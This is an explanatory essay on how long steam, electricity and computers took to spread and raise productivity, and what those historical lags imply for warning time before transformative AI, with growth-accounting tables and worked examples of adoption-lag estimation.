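# What diffusion lags of past general-purpose technologies imply for warning time before transformative AI

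## What is warning time, and why would the history of electricity bear on it?

Warning time is the interval between a signal that decision-makers would accept and the event they need to prepare for. For a hurricane, it runs from the forecast that leads a mayor to order an evacuation until landfall. Nobody knows how long it would be for transformative AI, which is roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People usually look for an estimate in the economic history of earlier technologies. Steam engines, electric motors and computers each took decades to raise national productivity.

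People draw opposite conclusions from that record. A long delay between an invention and its economic effect may mean that transformation is slow, so governments and workers can see it coming and adjust. Or it may mean that the figures they watch change long after the technology has begun to matter, and so give poor warning. The economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that optimism about AI is consistent with disappointing productivity growth, because the optimism is about the future while the statistics measure the past. They expect the gap between the two to be widest when an economy is restructuring around a new technology. But productivity growth would also be disappointing if no transformation were under way.

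### What kind of technology electricity was

Economists class electricity, like steam and the computer, as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. (The abbreviation "GPT" is unrelated to the name of OpenAI's models.) These three features come from a 1995 article by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. The third matters most. As Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb explain in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, when producers improve the technology, research becomes more rewarding for its users, and the users' inventions then encourage the producers to improve it again.

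*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares the light bulb with the dynamo. The light bulb raised output per hour while workplaces were installing it. Once every workplace had one, output per hour stayed at its higher level but grew no faster than before. The dynamo, which turns mechanical power into electricity, let factories replace the belts that carried power from a central engine, and owners could then change the layout of the whole building. Each redesign raised growth for a time, as the light bulb had, and because the redesigns overlapped, growth stayed high for longer.

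Baily and colleagues' third comparison is the microscope, an invention that makes research more productive. They conclude that generative AI has characteristics of both the dynamo and the microscope. The history of electricity is therefore only a partial guide, because it covers the dynamo but not the microscope. Baily and colleagues still warn that economies have historically been slow to absorb revolutionary technologies.

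### How spread differs from use

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among the people, firms and countries that could use it. Zvi Griliches found in 1957 that the share of American corn land under hybrid seed followed an S-shaped curve, and economists have fitted the same curve to many technologies since:

share of adopters at time *t* = *m* / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*))

Here *m* is the share the technology eventually reaches, *b* is the speed of adoption and *a* sets when the curve rises. The early part of the curve is easy to misread. With *b* at 0.5 a year, a technology takes about nine years to rise from 1 per cent of *m* to 50 per cent, and after the first four it has reached only 7 per cent.

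Intensity of use is how much each adopter uses a technology, which a count of adopters doesn't measure. A law firm whose staff occasionally ask a chatbot for a synonym counts as having adopted AI, and so does a firm that has one write the first draft of every contract. An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country or sector.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separate when a technology arrived from how much people used it. They do this with curves over time, such as the number of telephone lines relative to the size of each country's economy. The curves have much the same shape in every country, but a curve further to the right means telephones arrived later, and a lower one means people used them less. Across 25 technologies and 139 countries, the average adoption lag was 42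 years, and countries outside the West used the technologies about half as intensively as Western ones.

Other estimates are close. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, found an average lag of 45 years across 15 technologies. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in the World Intellectual Property Organization working paper *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, found a lag of 41 years across 31 technologies. It fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Part of that fall may be an artefact, because nothing invented after 2000 has existed long enough to show a 50-year lag.

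These averages are easy to misuse in arguments about AI. They include many poor countries, and they are based on when a technology arrived in each country. That can be long before the technology has its main effect on the world economy, or well after if the country imports a mature technology.

### What the productivity figures measure

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. A bakery that bakes 200 loaves in ten hours of work has a labour productivity of 20 loaves an hour. Total factor productivity is output relative to labour and capital inputs combined, so it rises only when the bakery makes more bread with the same hours and ovens.

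Statisticians estimate an economy's growth in total factor productivity as the output growth left after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital. Suppose output grows by 5 per cent, hours worked stay flat, the stock of machines and buildings grows by 10 per cent, and capital earns 30 per cent of national income. Labour productivity rises by 5 per cent. The extra capital accounts for 0.3 × 10 = 3 percentage points of that, which leaves 2 points for total factor productivity. *AI and the Economy* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI, which can add to output as another kind of capital or raise what an economy produces with its existing labour and capital. A boom in data centres could therefore raise output per hour through capital alone, before firms had found a better way of working.

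The productivity lag is the time between a technology's first practical use and a visible rise in national productivity growth. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, finds that steam, electricity and information technology had big effects only after a lag, which was substantial for steam and electricity. The model in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* can produce the same pattern, because a new general-purpose technology delivers its benefits only after firms have made enough complementary investment, meaning the redesign, training and other spending it needs. Until then, productivity grows slowly or even falls.

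### When would transformative AI have arrived?

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complained that most readers take the term to mean something much smaller, like what businesspeople call the "fourth industrial revolution."

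It is also hard to apply. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that nobody has made clear what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of. Growth rates can make the definition more precise. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used "transformative AI" for software that would multiply the world economy's growth rate by ten if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* puts Cotra's threshold at about 20 to 30 per cent a year, at which the world economy would double every three or four years. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets a much lower threshold of total factor productivity growth at least three to five times its historical average, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports.

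What counts as a warning depends on which definition of transformative AI we use. Suppose total factor productivity growth rises from 1 to 4 per cent a year. Transformative AI has then already arrived by Brynjolfsson and colleagues' definition, but by Cotra's it may still be well ahead, with the faster growth an early sign of it.

Definitions based on ability put the date even earlier. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines transformative AI as AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. That could happen in a laboratory. The years firms then spend installing the technology, which are the years the history of electricity is about, would come after the event and add nothing to the warning time. Cotra's proviso about profitable use also allows an earlier date, since a system could meet that definition while actual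 growth stayed ordinary. Muehlhauser explains that Open Philanthropy's forecasts concerned the date by which AI's impact would be more or less locked in, which may be well before anyone feels it.

### Warning time and the three intervals

With an event fixed, the definition is a subtraction:

warning time = date of the event − date on which decision-makers accept a signal

People tend to overlook acceptance. One good quarter of productivity growth may convince an enthusiast, but a finance ministry will want to see several years of it. The recognition lag is the time between a real change in the economy and the point at which observers can tell it from noise. If acceptance comes after the event, warning time is negative. Even a positive warning time can be too short, because two years' notice does little for a country that needs four years to pass and enforce a law.

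Three intervals go into the calculation, and arguments about AI often run them together:

- *U*, from capability to wide use. Electric motors worked long before most factories ran on them.
- *S*, from wide use to visible statistics. This includes the recognition lag.
- *D*, from capability to serious danger.

If decision-makers wait for national productivity figures, they accept the signal *U* + *S* years after the capability exists. The danger arrives *D* years after the capability exists, so warning time is *D* − (*U* + *S*). Each extra year of diffusion shortens warning time by a year, unless the danger also depends on diffusion.

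The dangerous capability may not be the one that makes firms more productive. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo treats them as separate sets of abilities, each followed by its own lag, and asks anyone who expects growth and danger to arrive together to explain why both the abilities and the lags should match. If the dangerous ability comes *g* years after the useful one, warning time becomes *g* + *D* − (*U* + *S*). If *g* is large enough, the productivity figures would still serve as a warning, because weaker AI would have shown up in them before dangerous AI existed.

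In an invented timeline, a company builds AI that can do most office work in year 0. Most firms depend on it by year 8, and by year 12 productivity growth has been high long enough for finance ministries to accept the change as real. *U* is therefore 8 and *S* is 4, which is fairly quick by the standards of electricity. Someone uses the AI to do irreversible harm in year 3, most office jobs disappear by year 10, and world growth reaches ten times its old rate in year 15. Suppose governments could have accepted tests of the AI's abilities in year 1, or surveys of its use in year 5. The table gives the warning time in years for each event under each signal.

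| Event | Ability tests (accepted year 1) | Surveys of use (accepted year 5) | Productivity figures (accepted year 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible harm, year 3 | 2 | −2 | −9 |
| Loss of most office jobs, year 10 | 9 | 5 | −2 |
| Tenfold growth, year 15 | 14 | 10 | 3 |

A government that watches only productivity gets three years' warning of tenfold growth, and if that is all it cares about, it may well think the system worked. But the same warning comes nine years after the irreversible harm. The numbers are made up, but the columns are probably in the right order, since an AI system has to be able to do a job before firms can use it for that job, and firms have to use it before their output can change.

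Slow diffusion gives more time before some events. Office jobs cannot disappear across a whole country before firms have installed whatever replaces the workers, so if *U* were 30 years instead of 8, the event in that row of the table would come decades later. The harm in year 3 would still occur in year 3. The history of electricity is evidence about *U* and *S*, but it provides very little about *D*, because nobody feared that a dynamo would do something irreversible while most factories still ran on steam.

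### Two inferences from the record

The first inference people draw is that AI will take decades to transform economies because past general-purpose technologies did. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, argues that AI may match steam and electricity but that, judging by the past, its full effect will take time. *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, uses electricity's 50-year transition to make a similar argument.

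Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, also reads the record as one of gradual change, but adds that if AI replaced human labour in most domains, its closest parallels would be the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Economists including Brynjolfsson, Agrawal and Korinek rejected the inference more directly in a statement they organised in 2026 (reported in Forbes, 2026), warning that AI could bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution over a vastly shorter time. The two camps disagree about whether the causes of the old delays still operate.

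The other inference is that transformation is not near because economic statistics show little sign of it. Kokotajlo reports hearing the argument that transformative AI must be at least five years away, because otherwise AI would already be adding at least a little to world growth. This assumes that AI's effects would appear early in the statistics, but they may not, and some may never appear. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek cite work by Coyle and Poquiz on how measures of GDP miss free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services.

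The two inferences are also harder to combine than they seem. If the figures show nothing unusual, someone who believes in long lags can reasonably infer that the *economic* transformation is still some way off, but not that the capability has yet to arrive, because with long lags the figures would look the same whether or not it had.

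## How long did steam, electricity and computers take to raise productivity?

By the usual count, steam took about 80 years to give its main boost to productivity, electricity about 40 and computers about 25. Each lag is measured between two dates that historians have some freedom to choose. Electricity's lag is 40 years if measured from Thomas Edison's light bulb, but only 25 if measured from when a typical American industry had begun to use electric motors.

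### Steam in Britain

Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines, and James Watt patented a much better one in 1769. Britain adopted steam power slowly. In 1830 steam and water power each supplied about 165,000 horsepower, and steam engines made up only about 1.5 per cent of the country's capital. Even in 1870 almost half of steam power went to mining and cotton mills, while farms and most services used hardly any.

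*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2004) estimates how much steam added to British labour productivity growth. The estimate combines the effects of extra equipment per worker and improvements in the equipment itself. Crafts measured the improvements by how much money they saved. One horsepower cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910, at constant prices. With 9.66 million horsepower in use, the saving was £37.7 million, or 1.8 per cent of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

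The table adds up the contributions of factory and mine engines, railways and steamships, in percentage points a year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam added almost nothing to productivity growth during the classic decades of the Industrial Revolution. Its contribution peaked between 1850 and 1870, at least 80 years after Watt's patent, and even then it was under half a percentage point a year. That contribution came from engines much more efficient than Watt's. His burned 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century burned about 5. Before those engines, a steamship on a long voyage had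 to carry so much coal that it had little room for cargo.

Railways raised productivity sooner. The Liverpool and Manchester line opened in 1830, and over the next 20 years railways added 0.16 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Nearly all of that (0.14 points) came from new capital per worker. Investors built so much track that by 1855 the railways' capital equalled 30 per cent of GDP. A construction boom on that scale can raise output per worker well before the technology matures.

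Crafts left out spillovers, such as the gains to manufacturers who could gather in larger centres after the Corliss, a steadier engine, reached Britain in 1861. Crafts thinks spillovers were negligible before 1850, so including them would probably strengthen the case for a late peak.

### Electricity in American factories

Edison introduced central power stations in 1881. At the end of the 1880s, electric motors still supplied less than 0.5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. The share was roughly 5 per cent in 1899 and 11 per cent in 1904. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, put the share at just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929.

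Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by 0.2 per cent a year from 1909 to 1919, then by 5.3 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929, as owners redesigned their factories around electric motors. This surge began 38 years after Edison's first power stations. Growth slowed to just under 2 per cent a year from 1929 to 1937.

The surge was also unusually broad. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries. A few lucky inventions would have helped only some industries, so the breadth points to something nearly all of them shared, such as electric power. The timing also fits electrification. David shows that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on total factor productivity growth only after its adoption passes the halfway mark, and electric power passed that mark in American factories at about the time the surge began.

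David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of electrification and a new labour market, so electricity should not be credited with the whole 5.3 per cent. In the decade before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year moved to the United States. The war stopped this migration, and laws passed in 1921 and 1924 kept most Europeans from resuming it. After 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to prices, was 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept their workers for longer.

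Britain and Japan provide a partial check on the American evidence. In Britain, total factor productivity growth in manufacturing rose from 0.6 per cent a year before the First World War to 1.9 per cent between 1924 and 1937. In Japan it rose from 2.2 per cent a year to 4.3 per cent in the 1920s, then fell back to 2.2. Both countries were electrifying their factories at the time, and both had smaller surges than the United States. They also needed less time to catch up. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. A country that adopts a technology late can copy what the pioneers learned by trial and error, so the 38-year lag applies to the pioneers.

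Productivity grew more slowly in the American private economy as a whole than in manufacturing. Total factor productivity across the private economy rose by about 22 per cent over the decade, or 2 per cent a year. On farms it rose by only 14 per cent. The national total was therefore a much weaker signal of change than the manufacturing figures.

### Computers in the United States

Large computers were in commercial use by the early 1950s, and Intel introduced the microprocessor, the chip that made personal computers possible, in 1971. Businesses bought computers quickly after that. David reports that computers' share of the services American businesses got from their equipment rose from 0.56 per cent in 1979 to 13.8 per cent in 1990.

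Computers did not seem to raise productivity. By one estimate that David helped to make, American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4 per cent a year from 1929 to 1966, but by only 0.04 per cent a year from 1966 to 1989. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This puzzle became known as the productivity paradox.

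The rise came in the second half of the 1990s, although many economists still doubted in early 2000 that it would last. Crafts reports estimates by the Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel for American businesses outside farming. The last column is the contribution of information technology (IT), including software and telecommunications equipment.

| Period | Labour productivity growth (% a year) | Contribution of IT (percentage points) |
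|---|---|---|
| 1974–90 | 1.36 | 0.68 |
| 1991–95 | 1.54 | 0.87 |
| 1996–2001 | 2.43 | 1.79 |

IT accounts for all of the increase between the first and last periods. The surge faded in the mid-2000s after about ten years, roughly as long as electricity's surge had lasted.

The first row of the table is odd, though, because IT provided half of all labour productivity growth in the years when Solow could not see the computer age in the statistics. Its contribution of 0.68 percentage points was larger than steam's at its peak. Crafts concludes that IT affected productivity quite fast, and suggests that the real paradox may be that people expected so much of it.

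Part of the gap between IT and steam comes from how statisticians measure computers. They count a faster machine as more capital even if it costs no more. Crafts estimates that this adds nearly 0.2 points to IT's contribution, so a fairer comparison might be about 0.5 points for IT against 0.41 for steam.

A technology can contribute a good deal to productivity without visibly raising national productivity growth, because other sources of growth may weaken at the same time. By Crafts's method, computers were raising productivity in the 1970s and 1980s, but the productivity lag, as defined here, ended only in about 1995, when national growth visibly rose. The later date is the relevant one for warning time because governments watch national growth, but it overstates how long computers took to become useful.

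### When did each technology start?

Comparing electricity with IT fairly requires a rule for when each began. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, date the start of each era to the year the technology reached 1 per cent diffusion in the median sector. For electricity, they measure its share of horsepower in each manufacturing industry, which gives 1894, the year the first hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls started up. For IT, they measure the share of computers and software in each sector's capital, which gives 1971. An era ends when the adoption curve flattens, which happened in about 1929 for electricity and had not happened for IT when they wrote.

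They acknowledge that other dates are defensible. Edison had his light bulb in 1879 and a large power station in New York by 1882, and a mainframe computer predicted the winner of the 1952 presidential election. The table shows how much the choice of date matters. The dates in the fourth column are approximate.

| Technology | Earlier start | Later start | Productivity surge or peak begins | Lag in years |
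|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | 1712, Newcomen's engine | 1769, Watt's patent | 1850 | 138 or 81 |
| Electricity (US) | 1879, Edison's light bulb | 1894, 1 per cent of median industry | 1919 | 40 or 25 |
| Computers (US) | 1952, election forecast | 1971, 1 per cent of median sector | 1995 | 43 or 24 |

The common claim that each technology raised productivity faster than the one before depends in large part on the choice of dates. Steam was slow by any count, but computers took slightly longer than electricity with the earlier dates and only one year less with the later ones. The lag declines steadily only if we mix the rules, counting 81 years from Watt's patent, 38 from Edison's power stations and 24 from the microprocessor. That makes the trend a weak basis for halving the lag again and predicting about 12 years for AI.

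Jovanovic and Rousseau found that productivity grew more slowly in both the electricity and IT eras than in the decades just before each technology arrived, while patents, new companies and company failures became more common. They also found that IT improved far faster than electricity. The price of electricity relative to other prices fell by a factor of about 10 over the twentieth century, while the price of computing fell by a factor of 10,000 in 40 years.

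Yet IT spread through American firms more slowly than electricity had, and households adopted personal computers only about as fast as earlier households had adopted electricity. One explanation Jovanovic and Rousseau offer is that buyers gain by waiting when prices are falling that fast. AI is also getting cheaper very quickly, but the history of computers suggests that this does not guarantee rapid adoption.

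Even close resemblances between the eras can be useless for prediction. David found that the share of factory power supplied by motors attached to individual machines grew by 26.2 per cent a year from 1899 to 1914, and that computers' share of equipment services grew by 26.4 per cent a year from 1979 to 1997. Although he had popularised the comparison between the computer and the dynamo, he warned that such matches were probably coincidences and that nobody could predict the computer's future from electricity's past.

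Jovanovic and Rousseau made a bolder forecast in January 2005. They wrote that growth in the first half of the twenty-first century would exceed that of the 1950s and 1960s, partly because a boom had followed electricity's slow start. American productivity growth slowed at about that time and stayed low through the 2010s. Robert Gordon, whom they name as a pessimist about IT, was much closer to the truth for those years. AI may still prove the forecast right, since the half-century has more than two decades left, but IT as they knew it did not produce the growth they expected.

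### How economists estimate when a technology reached a country

Economists have measured productivity lags for only a handful of technologies, mostly in the countries that led their development. They have far more estimates of adoption lags. As the previous section mentioned, Comin and Hobijn found an average of 45 years, and Fink and colleagues found 41. Economists usually have to infer when adoption began from the shape of the later adoption curve, because nobody recorded when, say, steamships first came into serious use in Argentina.

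The method treats a technology as a stream of new versions, such as successive designs of ship. While a country has only a few versions, each new one makes the technology much more useful, so use grows quickly. After many versions, one more makes little difference and growth settles down. In simplified form, and with the effects of national income taken out, Comin and Hobijn fit this curve:

ln(use) = *a* + *bt* + *c* ln(*t* − *T*)

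Here *t* is the current year and *T* is the year the technology arrived. The height *a* depends on how intensively the country uses the technology, and *b* is a steady trend. The last term adds *c*/(*t* − *T*) to the yearly growth rate, or *c*/5 five years after arrival and *c*/50 after fifty. If growth is slowing sharply in one country and hardly at all in another, the technology probably arrived more recently in the first.

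Comin and Hobijn estimate *b* and *c* from American data, which they trust most. For every other country, they keep those values and find the *T* that makes the curve fit best. For steam and motor ships, *T* is 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Measured from the first American steamboat patent in 1788, the lags are 25, 80, 113 and 171 years. Japan had more shipping than Argentina for much of the period, but its estimated adoption date is later because *T* is estimated from the bend in the curve, not its height.

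Estimates of when a country adopted a technology are often unreliable. If the data begin long after the technology arrived, the curve is already nearly flat and almost any early date will fit. A civil war can make it curve the wrong way. Some estimates put adoption more than ten years before the technology was invented. In the 2008 version of their paper, Comin and Hobijn discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise. Fink and colleagues kept only 57 per cent of theirs, and for second-generation (2G) mobile networks they could use 23 of 110 countries.

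These are some of the average lags that Fink and colleagues estimated, with the number of countries behind each one.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 38 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 73 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 60 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 35 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 21 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 63 |
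| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 43 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 32 |

The overall average of 41 years is typical of hardly any of these technologies. It depends heavily on which technologies are included, and 53 per cent of the country-technology pairs in the data involve inventions from before 1900. Lags also vary widely between countries. A tenth of countries had electricity within 19 years of its invention, while another tenth took 71 years or more.

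### Are the lags shrinking?

Adoption lags have shortened on average. Comin and Hobijn found that when an invention came ten years later, countries adopted it 4.3 years faster, and that this held equally before and after 1950. They add that the trend cannot go on forever.

Adoption lags have shortened more slowly in the rich countries where frontier AI is most likely to have its first large effects. Fink and colleagues estimate that the lag falls by about 1.1 per cent for each year later that a technology was invented, but by only 0.7 per cent in advanced economies. At the lower rate, a technology invented a century later would have about half the lag. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' levels of use have converged three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. This mostly reflects latecomers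 catching up faster, and doesn't show that the leading countries adopted technologies faster.

Fink and colleagues do find a large change after 1990. In advanced economies, lags for inventions since then appear to fall by 7 per cent a year, which would halve them every decade. But the estimate is based on 12 observations, as they point out, and its standard error is half its size. The only inventions since 1990 in their data are 2G, 3G and 4G, which are generations of the same technology. Their headline lag of 15 years for technologies invented after 2000 is also hard to reconcile with their own results. Only 3G and 4G are that recent, and their average lags are 7 and 2 years.

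The figure for 4G can mislead because it is based on how many people live within reach of a 4G signal, whether or not they have a phone that can use it. Fink and colleagues also date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009, when engineers had already finished most of the work. They date solar power from the first silicon cell at Bell Labs in 1954, decades before commercial use. If they had dated solar power from its commercial launch too, its lag would be much shorter than 56 years.

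Solar power and electric cars are modern technologies that spread slowly. Both depend on equipment that is expensive to build and replace, and Fink and colleagues suggest that infrastructure and government policy may explain their slow spread. Electric cars may have spread even more slowly than the table implies, because its 37 years start from a General Motors prototype in 1973, and Americans were already driving electric cars in the 1890s. The technologies that spread quickly are mostly networks and devices that people could add to what they already had. AI resembles them when someone opens a chatbot on a phone, but it may resemble solar power more when a company needs new buildings and power lines to run it.

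Even a very short adoption lag is weak evidence that productivity will rise soon. Fink and colleagues estimate that personal computers, invented in 1973, took 14 years to reach the average country. That was 1987, the year of Solow's remark. The United States had them earlier than most countries, but its productivity surge came about eight years after 1987.

### What happens if we apply these lags to AI?

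Suppose that AI will raise productivity either 40 years after it began, as electricity did, or 15 years after, which is close to the adoption lag for personal computers. Then we need to know when AI began. Here are four candidates:

| Start of the clock | 15-year lag | 40-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field | 1971 | 1996 |
| 2012, AlexNet, a neural network, wins an image-recognition contest by a wide margin | 2027 | 2052 |
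| 2017, Google researchers publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models | 2032 | 2057 |
| 2022, OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 2037 | 2062 |

The answers range from 1971 to 2062. We can rule out 1971, because AI produced no productivity boom that year. The 1996 answer is more instructive. Someone who made that forecast in 1956 would have seemed right, because American productivity began to surge at about that time, but the surge came from ordinary computers and had very little to do with AI.

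Even if we exclude 1956 as a start date, the projected boom could come anywhere from 2027 to 2062. The choice of lag moves that date by 25 years, and the choice of start date moves it by up to ten. If we include 1956, the start date matters far more than the lag. People can therefore cite the historical record for either an early or a late boom without getting any dates wrong.

We can narrow the range by starting AI's clock at the same kind of event as the lag we apply to it. Electricity's lag of about 40 years runs from the first commercial power stations. The closest equivalent for AI is probably a commercial product such as ChatGPT, and 40 years from its release in 2022 is 2062. If we start instead from the founding of AI as a field in 1956, we should start electricity from its founding science too. Michael Faraday discovered how to generate a current with a magnet in 1831, 88 years before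 the surge of the 1920s. The same lag from 1956 gives 2044. Jovanovic and Rousseau's rule, which starts the clock when a technology reaches 1 per cent diffusion in the median sector, gives a lag of 25 years. If AI reached that point in, say, 2023, its surge would come in 2048.

Matching the dates makes the exercise more consistent and narrows the range to 2044–2062. But all three answers depend on AI behaving like electricity. The 15-year lag is harder to match because it covers only the time a technology takes to reach a country, not the time from its arrival to the productivity gain.

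### Three cases, all of them successes

Steam, electricity and computers are a very small sample, and historians chose them because they changed the economy. A technology that never raised productivity has no lag to measure, so the sample leaves it out. Nuclear power is an example. In the 1950s enthusiasts promised electricity too cheap to meter, and David compares the hopes and fears about nuclear power with those about computers. A forecaster in 1955 who relied on the histories of steam and electricity would have expected nuclear power to transform the economy in a few decades, and could not have learned from those histories that it might never do so.

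The cross-country averages have the same problem. Fink and colleagues selected major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, so their 41-year average excludes technologies that did not spread as widely. The expected wait is longer in the early years of a new technology, when people do not yet know whether it will be widely adopted.

The selection of technologies can also make lags look too long. If railways count as a general-purpose technology in their own right, they had a short lag. They were adding to British productivity growth within 20 years of the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester line, at a time when steam engines in factories and mines had contributed almost nothing for 60 years. David and Wright, however, complain that economists' lists of general-purpose technologies have grown to include railways, lasers, the internet and even the factory system,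 and doubt that history has been long enough for so many revolutions.

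## Why did the gains take so long?

American manufacturers began running machines on electric motors in the early 1880s, but their productivity did not surge until after 1919. Historians have blamed the delay on old factories, expensive power, unsuitable machines and inexperienced managers, among other things. We need to consider these causes separately, because AI's gains will take as long only if some of them, or others just as slow to overcome, also apply to AI.

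### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical factory of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel powered all the machines. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks. Every shaft turned all day, even if only a few machines were working, and turning the shafts used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work, and a broken shaft could stop every machine in a room.

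At first, owners who bought an electric motor put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts. In the 1890s, one motor drove 1,200 looms at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the work inside did not change. Factories that needed a lot of power and had no cheap source of electricity still did better with steam.

The next step was group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. A department could switch off its shaft when it had no work, and a breakdown stopped only that department. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But energy was usually only 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of making a product, so using less coal saved at most about 1 per cent of total costs.

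Unit drive put a motor on each machine and eliminated the shafts. It usually cost somewhat more to install than group drive. A motor that drove a whole group needed only enough power for the group's average load, but with unit drive each motor had to handle its machine's peak load, so a factory often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. Owners bought it anyway because it let them produce more. They could arrange machines in the order of the work, use overhead cranes where the shafts had been, and control speeds more precisely. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same building.

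In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that factories with electric drive often produced 20 to 30 per cent more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. His figures came from manufacturers who had chosen to electrify, so they may well overstate the typical gain.

David and Wright explain that unit drive also let owners build a new kind of plant, with a single storey and materials moving in a line from one machine to the next. The walls could be lighter because they no longer had to support shafts. By a 1934 estimate, moving materials took more than 20 per cent of the average factory's wage bill, so a better layout could save far more than using less coal.

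*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) uses records of 714 North Carolina cotton mills from 1905 to 1926. Mills that electrified raised output per worker by 10 per cent and total factor productivity by 9 per cent, relative to mills that did not. Extra machinery and power explained little of these gains, so Damron attributes most of them to reorganisation. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were also much more productive than those that kept some steam or water power, but this may be because better-run mills were more likely to convert completely.

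Gains of this size cannot explain the surge of the 1920s. Electricity's share of factory power rose by less than 30 percentage points in that decade. If every newly electrified factory had gained 9 per cent, manufacturing as a whole would have gained less than 3 per cent, or about half a year's growth at the rate of the 1920s. But Damron's records show only whether a mill ran wholly or partly on electricity, so they miss changes in how it used that power, such as an all-electric mill's move from group drive to unit drive. Much of the surge probably came from factories that already had motors and learned to use them better, or from causes other than electricity. Growth-accounting studies that Damron cites attribute between a quarter and a half of the surge to electrification.

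### Old factories that still worked

David and Wright attribute the slow adoption before the 1920s largely to old factories that were still too useful to scrap. Suppose an old steam-powered mill can make cloth for 10 cents a yard in wages, cotton and coal. A new electric mill could do it for 8 cents, plus 3 cents a yard to pay for the building and machines, or 11 cents in total. The owner of the old mill has already paid for it, so keeping it is cheaper than replacing it. Someone with no mill would have to pay for a building and machines either way, so they would choose electricity. Electricity therefore spreads only as fast as people build new mills or old ones wear out.

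A simple calculation shows how long that can take. Suppose owners replace 5 per cent of the remaining old plant each year, and only new plant can use the technology fully. After *t* years,

share of plant that has changed = 1 − 0.95^*t*

This reaches one half after about 14 years. The rate of replacement makes a large difference:

| Old plant replaced each year | Years until half has changed | Years until 80 per cent has changed |
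|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 23 | 53 |
| 5 per cent | 14 | 31 |
| 10 per cent | 7 | 15 |

Growth shortens the wait because an expanding industry adds new plant as well as replacing old plant. If the total stock grows by 3 per cent a year and owners replace 5 per cent of the remaining old plant each year, half the stock is new after about nine years.

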